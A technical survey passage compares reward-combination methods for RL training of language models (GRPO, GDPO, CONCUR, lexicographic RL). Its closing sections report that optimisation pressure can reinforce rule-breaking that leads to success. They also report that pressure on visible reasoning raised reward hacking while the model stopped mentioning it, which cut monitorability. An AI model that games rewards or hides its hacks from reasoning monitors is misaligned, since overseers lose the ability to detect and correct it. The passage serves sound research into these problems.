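GDPO modestly outperforms GRPO. The mean-only result is more surprising, because the model learned to call tools about as well as under GRPO but never learned the layout. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the division can make training unstable.

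The point values offer another explanation. A mean-only advantage preserves them, so the model loses 1 point for a layout error and up to 6 for a bad tool call. If the required layout made early tool calls even slightly less accurate, the model would do better without it. When all the tool calls in a group score the same, GRPO enlarges the layout signal to full strength. This model may have learned its format through the same enlargement that ruined Wang's agents.

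The second experiment gave reasoning models 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for finishing within 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, the 1.5B model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 of the 500 steps, and its accuracy fell at first. It later recovered under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 and the share of answers over the limit:

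| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

Across three models and five tests, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in 10 and tied in one. These runs also used dynamic sampling. If that sampling filtered prompts by correctness, as in *DAPO*, it removed the silent prompts, so the runs don't show how GDPO handles them.

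### Separate scaling on a silent prompt

When every answer fails, the standardised task reward is zero for all of them, which leaves only the auxiliary reward, $w z_i$. The weight no longer cancels, which is an improvement on GRPO. But the size of the differences between answers does cancel. The table shows the largest advantage among four wrong answers, before GDPO's batch step and with the population standard deviation:

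| Auxiliary scores and weight | GRPO | GDPO | Mean-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, weight 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, weight 0.01 | 1.34 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| 0.500, 0.502, 0.504, 0.506, weight 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.13 | 0.0003 |

The answers in the last row are practically identical, but GDPO pushes them apart as hard as those in the first row. The batch step can strengthen this push. If 90% of groups are silent, the batch's standard deviation is small, so a weight of 0.1 has roughly the effect of 0.3. If every group is silent, the standard deviation is proportional to the weight, so the weight cancels, as it does in GRPO.

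Wang scaled the prediction reward separately in this way, with a weight of 0.1, in two runs of the 4B agent. Neither collapsed, but both did worse than their baselines on the later test:

| Seed and method | Success late in training | Later test | Unfamiliar games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First seed, baseline | 49.5% | 42.9% | 42.1% |
| First seed, separate scaling | 31.2% | 27.9% | 30.0% |
| Second seed, baseline | 39.1% | 40.7% | 37.1% |
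| Second seed, separate scaling | 42.2% | 32.1% | 26.4% |

The second run was slightly ahead of its baseline during training. On the later test, both runs scored about 9 points or more below the worst of three baseline runs. The drop in score seems real, although there were only two seeds.

In all-fail groups, the prediction reward contributed about 0.07 to the advantage under separate scaling and about 0.10 under the mean-only version, which did no harm. Wang concludes that size alone does not explain the damage, and calls separate scaling a capped copy of the same amplifier. But this comparison leaves out the task reward. A mean-only advantage keeps the 10 points for success at full size, so the prediction reward is about a hundredth as large as the task reward. Separate scaling gives both rewards the same spread before applying the weight, so the prediction reward is about a tenth as large.

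### Paying the extra reward only for success

A gate gives an auxiliary reward in full only when the task reward is high enough, as with length bonuses for correct answers only. When the task reward is binary (0 or 1), a gate gives every wrong answer an auxiliary reward of zero. A group in which every answer is wrong therefore produces no reward-driven update under GRPO, GDPO or a mean-only advantage.

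Liu and colleagues turned to gates because lowering a reward's weight didn't reliably make the model prioritize accuracy. With the 7B model, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. A reward with a sharp threshold also stops having an effect once nearly every answer is within the limit, and 500 steps were enough to reach that point even with a low weight.

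They then gave the length point only to correct answers. Under GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers were too long, and accuracy on the other four tests stayed the same or fell by about a point. With this gate in place, lowering the length reward's weight steadily loosened the length limit, as a designer would expect.

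The search agent in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* had a reward with five components. When these were added together, the agent learned to exploit the sum and training collapsed. Verma replaced the sum with a correctness gate based on SiLU (also called Swish), a function that rises smoothly instead of switching on at a threshold. When the reward rises while test scores fall, the book recommends checking the individual components and then using this gate. It mentions one reward that climbed for 1,302 steps as accuracy dropped.

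Training collapsed when Verma removed the other components and rewarded only answer accuracy, but not with the combined reward. Without rewards for good behaviour, the agent made far too many tool calls. Verma also tried GDPO and counts it as a failure.

A smooth gate has the same weakness under group standardisation as the multiplied length score in GR³. If every answer in a group is equally correct, the gate scales all their scores by the same factor, and standardisation cancels that factor unless it is zero or extremely small.

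Gates can also remove more than the designer intended. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*, asked a model about an image and about a transformed copy, such as a mirror image, and rewarded consistent answers. They gave this bonus only when both answers were correct, so that the model could not earn it by being consistently wrong. Every correct answer to the original question therefore receives the same bonus, which is proportional to the number of correct answers to the transformed question. If accuracy is scored 0 or 1, the bonus only increases the reward for a correct answer, and standardisation cancels that increase. The bonus still raises the weight of accuracy relative to the format reward, but any larger benefit probably comes from training on the transformed questions.

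### Eight correct answers

A gate opens for every answer when all of them are correct, which leaves the auxiliary reward in sole charge of the update.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, show how strong this effect is under GDPO. Suppose all eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and seven get the same length reward while one gets 0.01 less. Both rewards have a weight of 1. The standardised task reward is zero, and the slightly longer answer gets a score of

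$$-\frac{7}{\sqrt 8} \approx -2.47$$

whether the difference is 0.01 or 0.5. Now suppose four answers are correct, with full length rewards, and four are wrong. Each wrong answer loses on both rewards and gets −1.87. A trivial difference in length can therefore cost a correct answer more than being wrong costs in another group. (A single wrong answer among eight would get −4.95, so the comparison depends on the group.)

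In their training runs, the length reward was full up to a reference length and fell to zero at twice that length:

$$s = 1 - \left(\frac{\text{length} - \text{reference}}{\text{reference}}\right)^2$$

An answer 10% over the reference loses 0.01. With a reference of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,100 tokens could get the −2.47.

Leng and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. The task reward was 0 or 1 for mathematics, the share of tests passed for programming, and a weighted share of criteria met for the other two. Every task also had an auxiliary length reward, and writing had a second auxiliary reward from a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer. When the task reward was below one half, the gate stopped either auxiliary reward from exceeding it.

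With Qwen3-4B-Base, setting all five auxiliary rewards to zero raised the average mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. Halving their weights instead produced only about a quarter of the mathematics gain. The share was 9% with Qwen3-8B-Base and 28% with OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

The length reward may have hurt mathematics because it favored short answers. The reference length came from correct answers the model had written before training, so the reward discouraged the model from learning to reason at greater length, though it could use up to 32,768 tokens at test time. The enlargement of tiny differences is probably not the main reason. A mean-only advantage would have removed it, since a difference of 0.01 then produces a penalty of only 0.009. But taking the division out of GRPO changed the mathematics score by −0.7, 1.9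 and 2.4 points on the three models, far less than dropping the auxiliary rewards did.

Late in training with GDPO, all-pass groups also made up only 16% of the mathematics groups in the update. The length reward also ranks correct answers in groups with some wrong ones, and no run removed its influence only from the all-pass groups.

The loss in writing has a different source. The auxiliary rewards added information about qualities that the criteria missed but the writing tests measured. They were rarely needed to distinguish between responses that met every criterion, because almost no writing response did.

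### Keeping the task's order

CONCUR tries to keep the useful part of an auxiliary reward and remove the part that conflicts with the task. After GDPO's separate standardisation, it replaces the auxiliary scores $z$ with the closest scores $\hat z$ that respect the order of the task rewards $p$:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_v \sum_i (v_i - z_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i \ge v_j \ \text{ whenever } \ p_i > p_j$$

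A second condition makes the scores equal for all answers with the maximum task reward of 1. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace the auxiliary scores of all answers at the maximum with their average.
2. Sort the answers by task reward, and by auxiliary score where the task rewards are equal.
3. Go through the list from the bottom. Wherever a score is lower than the one before it, merge the two into a block and give both their average. Keep merging until no block has a lower average than the one before it.
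4. Add the results to the other standardised rewards, using the original weights, and scale the sums over the batch.

In this example, answer B has a better length reward than C although it did worse on the task, and D and E are both perfect:

| Answer | Task reward | Length reward | Standardised | After step 1 | After step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
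| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The length reward no longer favours B over C, or D over E. CONCUR does not standardise the scores again, because that would scale the remaining differences back up to full size. If all the answers are perfect, step 1 sets every auxiliary score to zero.

Leng and colleagues prove that if the task reward gates every other reward, the total reward never ranks a worse answer above a better one in the same group. When the task reward is 0 or 1, the only part of the auxiliary reward that remains is its average gap between right and wrong answers. For mathematics, this multiplies the task signal by a factor between 1 and 2. Under CONCUR, the length reward therefore stops favouring short correct answers in mathematics, and the length scores of correct answers fell during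 training.

The method does not cover silent prompts whose answers tie below the maximum task reward. If eight programs each pass 60% of the tests but differ in length, the length reward alone ranks them, at full strength. Leng and colleagues leave such ties alone because another sample might have scored higher, which is impossible when the answers tie at the maximum.

The table compares the default version with GDPO. Each cell gives the average for mathematics, for writing and for all 15 tests:

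| Model | GDPO | GDPO without auxiliary rewards | CONCUR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.3 / 62.3 / 54.3 | 49.2 / 57.0 / 56.7 | 48.8 / 68.6 / 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.6 / 66.2 / 58.4 | 55.5 / 61.6 / 60.5 | 56.4 / 73.6 / 64.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 50.2 / 58.6 / 53.9 | 59.4 / 49.9 / 57.8 | 56.5 / 61.5 / 59.1 |

On every model, CONCUR had a higher overall average than the seven other methods that kept the auxiliary rewards. OLMo still did better at mathematics and programming without auxiliary rewards.

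The writing scores warrant more caution because the same judge model scored responses in training and in these tests. A second judge from another model family also scored CONCUR above GDPO, but by smaller margins (2.2, 5.6 and 0.9 points instead of 6.3, 7.4 and 2.9).

One version enforces the task's order but lets auxiliary rewards rank perfect answers, and comparing it with the others shows where the gains come from. It raised writing scores by at least 4.5 points over GDPO on every model. On mathematics problems, it computes the same totals as GDPO before the batch step, and its scores differed from GDPO's by 0.7 to 1.3 points. Treating all perfect answers as equal then added at least 6.6 points in mathematics, much more than those incidental differences.

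### Choosing among correct answers

Ignoring differences between correct answers can waste information. One correct solution may be a better example to learn from than another, even though a checker gives both a score of 1.

An adaptive version of CONCUR lets an auxiliary reward rank perfect answers if it has usually agreed with the task reward on passing answers of different quality. The average agreement over at least 61 groups must exceed zero by two standard errors. In instruction following, where more than half of the passing answers were perfect, the adaptive version let the length reward rank perfect answers at nearly every step. Its scores differed from the default version's by 0.4, −0.5 and −1.1 points on the three models. These differences show no sign of a benefit, although the tests don't give credit for shorter answers.

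Gwak and Ritter provide the best case for ranking correct answers, from a setting without advantages. They collected 2,967 verified correct answers to past AIME problems from Qwen3-1.7B, and then trained the same model to imitate them. One run gave every answer the same weight. Another gave more weight to answers whose uncertainty varied over the whole solution but changed smoothly from one part to the next. Each answer had a score $q$ between 0 and 1, and its weight among the $m$ correct answers to the same problem was

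$$w_i = m\,\frac{e^{2q_i}}{\sum_j e^{2q_j}}$$

This formula avoids the problem that group standardisation creates. The weights of two answers can differ by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, and nearly equal scores give nearly equal weights. The model also learns from every correct answer. Under GRPO, any difference in auxiliary reward within an all-pass group gives at least one correct answer a negative advantage, which makes the model less likely to produce that answer.

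Average accuracy over four tests was 25.9% before training, 27.6% with equal weights and 29.5% with the preference. The gain from the preference over equal weights was 1.93 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 3.44. But in that average, the 30 problems of AIME 2026 count as much as the 272 of MinervaMath, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions. About 60% of the gain came from AIME. When every problem counts equally, the gain is 0.98 points, with an interval of −0.30 to 2.29. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs.

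The evidence from the reinforcement-learning runs, which rewarded agreement with the majority, is weaker. On the three tests the model had not trained on, adding the same preference as a small adjustment raised scores by 1.22 points, with an interval of −0.25 to 2.85. With Qwen3-4B, the average over four tests was exactly the same with and without the preference.

Gwak and Ritter also shuffled the adjustments among the agreeing answers to each problem, which kept the size and spread of the rewards but broke their connection with particular answers. On the three mathematics and science tests they report for this control, the average was 31.6% without any adjustment, 33.5% with shuffled adjustments and 33.8% with the real ones. Shuffled adjustments thus produced nearly nine tenths of the small gain. Much of the benefit may come simply from updating the model on unanimous groups, whichever answers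 the update favours, although purely random scores raised the average only to 32.0%.

Choosing the preference is also difficult. A separate language model rated the reasoning in correct answers without being told how they had been selected. It rated answers written with high confidence above randomly chosen ones, and for the 1.7B model it rated the smoothly varying answers below the random ones. Yet in the imitation experiment, training on the smoothly varying answers gave a better result (29.5%) than training on the high-confidence ones (28.1%).

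## Stating which reward comes first

Gates and separate scaling adjust a weighted sum of rewards, but the coefficients in that sum don't specify which reward comes first. A designer can also write the objective in a different form that makes the order explicit.

### What a coefficient says

A coefficient sets a rate of exchange. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a short answer earns a bonus of 0.1. The model then gains by writing short answers whenever they lower its chance of success by less than 10 percentage points. The table compares long and short working on three problems, with the total expected reward in brackets:

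| Problem | Success with long working | Success with short working | Better choice at 0.1 | Better choice at 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 50% | 42% | Short (0.52 against 0.50) | Long (0.50 against 0.43) |
| Very hard | 2% | 0% | Short (0.10 against 0.02) | Long (0.02 against 0.01) |
| Out of reach | 0% | 0% | Short (0.10 against 0) | Short (0.01 against 0) |

In the first two rows, the outcome depends on the coefficient. In the last row, success is the same either way, so any positive coefficient favours the short answer.

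"Correctness comes first" means never giving up any success for brevity, however small the loss. No positive coefficient on the brevity bonus guarantees this, because the bonus will always outweigh a small enough loss of success. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives Asimov's three laws of robotics as an example of such a ranking of objectives, and notes that there is generally no straightforward way to write one as a single reward.

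The update can also depart from the rate the designer chose. On the very hard problem with a coefficient of 0.01, a model that uses long and short working equally often succeeds 1% of the time, so 92% of groups of eight are all-fail, meaning every attempt fails. With a mean-only advantage, those groups push weakly towards short working and the rare successes push strongly towards long working, so the average update favours long working, as it should. Group standardisation scales the push from all-fail groups up to full strength, which makes the average update favour short working.

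### Constraints

In constrained optimisation, the designer maximises one quantity while requiring another to reach a set level. If task success $J_{\text{task}}$ must reach $d$ and the auxiliary quantity $J_{\text{aux}}$ is what training maximises, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = J_{\text{aux}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(J_{\text{task}}(\theta) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(d - J_{\text{task}})\big)$$

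Here $\lambda$ is the multiplier and $\eta$ is its step size. The multiplier grows while success is below the target and shrinks once success is above it, as in EIPO, the method that limited curiosity bonuses in Atari games.

This doesn't help on a silent prompt, even though it seems to put the task first. With a target of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the multiplier for a model that never succeeds rises by 0.05 per step, to 50 after 1,000 steps. But the task gradient on that prompt is zero, so multiplying it by 50 still leaves only the auxiliary gradient.

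A large multiplier on the task reward can still help when other prompts in the batch have some successes. If the advantage only subtracts the group mean, the multiplier enlarges the task gradient on those prompts, so prompts with no successes contribute a smaller share of the update. Group standardisation removes most of this benefit, because it gives an all-fail group as much total weight as a group with both passes and failures, whatever the multiplier.

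The designer can instead maximise task success and put a cap on an auxiliary quantity, such as average length $C$:

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = J_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(C(\theta) - d\big)$$

The multiplier now grows only while answers exceed the cap. Once they are short enough, it falls to zero and the pressure to shorten them ends, even if every answer is still wrong. A fixed length penalty would have kept shortening them.

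The pressure to shorten answers doesn't end at once, though. Suppose the cap is 4,000 tokens, the multiplier has reached 0.2, and answers now average 3,500 tokens, 12.5% under the cap. If the multiplier falls by 0.01 times that fraction per step, it takes 160 steps to reach zero. Until then, answers keep getting shorter unless the task reward counteracts the pressure.

An average can also hide what happens on silent prompts. If solvable problems benefit from long answers, the multiplier may settle at a positive value, and the model can meet the cap by shortening its answers to problems it never solves. Group standardisation makes this worse when the length term is part of the reward, because any ordinary positive multiplier then has full effect in an all-fail group. A cap therefore works more predictably on a loss-side term. These limits follow from the algebra, and no experiment in the literature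 discussed here isolates them.

The entropy controller in the 2025 Skywork recipe switches off its bonus once entropy passes the target, so it is close to a constraint that sets a minimum, rather than a cap, on an auxiliary quantity.

### Priority orders

Skalse and colleagues developed lexicographic reinforcement learning, which ranks objectives in strict order of priority, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses later letters only to break ties. A lexicographically optimal policy maximizes the first reward and, among all policies that do so, earns the most of the second.

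One version of their method learns a separate Q-value for each reward and chooses an action like this:

1. Find the highest Q-value for the first reward.
2. Keep every action within a small tolerance $\tau$ of it, and discard the rest.
3. Repeat with the second reward among the actions that remain, and so on.
4. Choose at random among the actions left at the end.

Before any success, every action has a first Q-value of zero, so step 2 keeps them all and the second reward alone determines the choice. On a silent prompt, strictly prioritizing the task therefore gives the same result as a small coefficient in the last row of the table.

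Skalse and colleagues prove that this version converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A model facing a hard problem is far from meeting that condition. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference between two actions' true values, which a designer generally can't know in advance. For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues show that the eventual loss in the first reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 1, which is uninformative for a task whose maximum reward is 1.

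Their policy-gradient version is closer to how developers train language models. It improves the first objective quickly and the second slowly, under the constraint that the first doesn't fall more than $\tau$ below the level it has reached. In practice, the algorithm adds the objectives together with weights that change at every step. But as with EIPO, if the agent has never succeeded at the task, every policy meets the constraint, so the second objective can take over.

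One of their experiments shows such a tie with safety ranked first. An agent steered a car through a busy intersection, with 10 points for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision. The lexicographic algorithms had to minimise collisions first. None of the algorithms tested had a noticeably lower collision penalty than a random driver, yet they still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully by optimising the second objective. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a designer who ranked safety first would probably prefer that the car not move.

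Language-model training has used priority among rewards in at least two ways in 2026. CONCUR applies it to each pair of answers in a group, so that a length reward can't favour the answer that did worse on the task. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, applied it to whole groups when they trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write shorter reasoning. They adapted this reward from earlier work:

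$$r_i = c_i - g\;\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\text{med}}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, and $\ell_{\text{med}}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the median and maximum lengths in the group. The switch $g$ is 1 only if every answer in the group is correct.

A group whose answers all fail gives no signal about length, and a group with both right and wrong answers trains only correctness. This rule protects silent prompts better than ordinary lexicographic learning does, because the answers must tie at the maximum reward before length counts.

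In an all-pass group, the longest answer loses its whole reward, even if it is only one token longer than the next. Answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens lose 0, 0, 0.33 and 1 point respectively, and answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens lose the same amounts.

### Agreement between gradients

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, use an auxiliary loss only when it pushes the parameters in a direction that also helps the main task. They measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. With $G$ for the main gradient and $V$ for the auxiliary one, the weighted rule is

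$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\Big(G + V\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(G,V)\big)\Big), \qquad \cos(G,V) = \frac{G\cdot V}{\lVert G\rVert\,\lVert V\rVert}$$

For example, suppose the main loss is $(\theta-10)^2$ and the auxiliary loss is $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, gradient descent on either loss increases $\theta$, so the auxiliary loss helps. At $\theta = 5$, the main loss still increases $\theta$ towards 10, but the auxiliary loss decreases it towards 0, so the rule ignores the auxiliary loss.

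The experiment used 1,000 small grid worlds. A teacher had learned to collect rewards of 5 and 10 points, and the 10-point rewards were then removed. After 10,000 steps, an agent trained only on the remaining reward scored slightly more than 1 point. Adding a loss for imitating the teacher gave about 1 point, and using that loss only when the two losses' gradients agreed gave about 3. With a perfect teacher, always adding the losses worked better, because noise in the gradients made the agreement check reject useful advice.

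On an all-fail prompt the main gradient is zero, so the cosine is zero divided by zero. What happens next depends on the code. Suppose it returns zero, as it will if the programmer has added a small constant to the denominator. The weighted rule then switches the auxiliary loss off. Du and colleagues mostly used an unweighted rule, which they describe in three ways that differ at exactly this value:

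| Description of the unweighted rule | Auxiliary gradient used when the cosine is 0 |
| --- | --- |
| Algorithm: use it if the cosine is at least 0 | All of it |
| Formula: multiply it by (sign of the cosine + 1)/2 | Half of it |
| Text: use it only if the cosine is above 0 | None of it |

The difference hardly matters for ordinary gradients, because they are almost never exactly perpendicular. But on silent prompts, it determines whether the auxiliary loss takes over completely or has no effect.

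Their convergence proof guarantees that the weighted rule reaches a point where the main loss is flat, but a model that always fails may already be at such a point. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether to switch the auxiliary loss off there. Switching it off prevents a takeover but also disables a bonus meant to help the model find its first success.

Applying the test to a whole batch may be more useful. If shorter answers lower accuracy on prompts with some successes, the two batch gradients will tend to conflict, and the test can switch off the length term on the silent prompts too. This is an inference that assumes what hurts on solvable problems also hurts on unsolved ones. The test may also react slowly. In an image-classification experiment by Du and colleagues, it began to block a harmful auxiliary task only after about 15,000 steps.

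GD²PO, a related language-model method, compares advantages instead of gradients and drops answers for which different rewards give conflicting advantages. Leng and colleagues tested it against ordinary GDPO on 15 tests. GD²PO averaged 54.1 against GDPO's 54.3 for Qwen3-4B-Base, 57.4 against 58.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base, and 55.7 against 53.9 for OLMo-3-7B. On a silent prompt, the task advantage is zero and can't conflict with the auxiliary one, so this filter would probably keep the answers and let the auxiliary reward rank them.

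### Checks during training

Since none of these objectives reliably handles silent prompts, a designer needs to measure how much those prompts affect a run. The simplest way is to count all-fail and all-pass prompts separately. Wang tracked the all-fail share in the ALFWorld runs, and Leng and colleagues tracked the share of mathematics groups with all perfect answers. Like a filter, the count has to use the task reward alone, or it will miss groups in which a format or length reward still gives the answers different scores.

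Another check is to measure how much of the variation within each group comes from each reward. If the total is $r = \sum_k w_k r_k$, the share of reward $k$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(w_k r_k,\ r)}{\mathrm{var}(r)}$$

and the shares add up to 1. In the first section's example with a coefficient of 0.1, the auxiliary reward's share was about 4% when two of the four answers were correct and 100% when all four were wrong. An average over the batch would blur the two cases together, so the log should report them separately. This formula is a suggestion based on the algebra, and none of the experiments described here used it.

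Leng and colleagues logged a similar measure, the cosine between each answer's final advantage and its standardised task reward. For writing tasks late in training, it was at most 0.76 under GDPO and at least 0.92 under CONCUR. But a high cosine doesn't prove that the auxiliary rewards are harmless. In the first 20 steps of their 4B run, the mathematics length reward had a cosine of at least 0.75 with the task reward, yet the model did much better in mathematics without the auxiliary rewards.

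For loss-side terms, the comparable check is the size of each term's gradient, which Du and colleagues' method already computes separately. The loss value is a poor substitute. Fontana and colleagues point out that advantages sum to zero within a group, so the loss mostly reflects incidental factors and doesn't reliably indicate progress. They also prove that Adam's momentum keeps moving the parameters after the gradient that caused the movement has vanished, so a term's logged gradient can fall to zero while its earlier gradients still affect the update.

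A designer could also train briefly with the task reward set to zero and watch accuracy on held-out problems. No source here uses this as a routine check, but the format-only experiments were effectively the same test, and they improved a 7B mathematics model and ruined a 0.5B one. If the auxiliary terms are all in the reward and the algorithm standardises rewards within groups, scaling all their coefficients by the same factor hardly changes the result, so the designer can run this test before choosing the overall scale.

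The test shows a worst case, because in real training the task reward opposes the auxiliary terms on some prompts. A short run can also miss slow damage, such as the length-penalty collapses that began only after 400 steps.

### Safety terms with small weights

Developers may also want to penalize dangerous behavior, such as breaking a security rule. The same arithmetic applies to that penalty, with an uncomfortable result.

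Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an answer that breaks the rule loses 0.1 points. Four of eight answers break the rule and succeed, and the other four obey it and fail. The rewards are 0.9 and 0, so group standardisation gives the rule-breaking answers an advantage of +1. On a harder prompt, all eight answers fail and four of them break the rule. The rewards are −0.1 for those four and 0 for the rest, so the rule-breaking answers get an advantage of −1.

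The penalty therefore has full effect when breaking the rule gains nothing and no effect when breaking it leads to success. Raising the penalty to 0.5 leaves both advantages unchanged. In the first group, breaking the rule remains advantageous until the penalty reaches 1, the full value of a correct answer.

A mean-only advantage gives +0.45 and −0.05, which removes the distortion on the hard prompt. It still reinforces rule-breaking on the other prompt because the designer set the penalty at 0.1. With that penalty, breaking the rule increases expected reward whenever it raises the model's chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

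Another problem is that the safety term itself goes silent when violations are rare. If one answer in 1,000 breaks the rule, only about 0.8% of groups of eight contain a violation. The other groups provide no training signal about the rule, however large the safety term's coefficient.

Setting a limit on the rate of violations avoids having to guess how heavily to penalize them. The multiplier rises as long as violations exceed the limit, and in the first group above it can pass 1 and make obeying the rule the better choice. This works only if some sampled answers obey the rule and others break it, because otherwise the multiplier again multiplies zero.

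Giving safety first priority prevents the trade, but it can make the agent useless. In a grid world with unsafe squares, one of Skalse and colleagues' lexicographic algorithms was the safest of those tested but never earned any reward. A good safety score can also be misleading. Wang's collapsed agent made almost no invalid actions, but it completed no tasks. The examples with a rule-breaking penalty are only calculations, and none of these studies tested them by training a language model with a small safety penalty.

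### Length, style and readable reasoning

Safety researchers are particularly interested in length and style terms because people and monitoring programs read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to spot bad intentions. Researchers call a model monitorable if an observer can identify important aspects of its behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm.

In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues studied how training affects monitorability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* As proxies, they measured how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows (controllability). They found that better text prediction by the base model and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a written chain, while reinforcement learning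 and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. They expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

They call the two proxies imperfect. Both concern what a model can do, and a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so. The results therefore don't show that a length or style reward makes reasoning less readable. The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on the setting, because OpenAI earlier reported that controllability fell quickly with more post-training.

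*Monitorability Is Trainable* provides more direct evidence. Its reward for short reasoning never traded correctness for length, yet Bakker and Anwar report in their summary that the compressed reasoning became less monitorable. Putting correctness first protected accuracy, but the objective included nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Further training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output improved monitorability again. The compressed model was a deliberate test case, so it doesn't show how much a mild length penalty in ordinary training would reduce monitorability.

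Rewarding the content of the reasoning, rather than its length or style, can do more obvious harm by making the reasoning a less accurate account of the model's behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put reward pressure on the model's visible thoughts. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed about constant.

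A style reward on the final answer alone might still affect the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several suspected causes of lost monitorability, including that the same model writes both the graded answer and the ungraded reasoning. Style rewards can also make reasoning easier to read, as DeepSeek's language-consistency reward did. None of these results separates silent prompts from the rest, so it is unknown whether a small length or style term harms readability more on problems the model can't solve.
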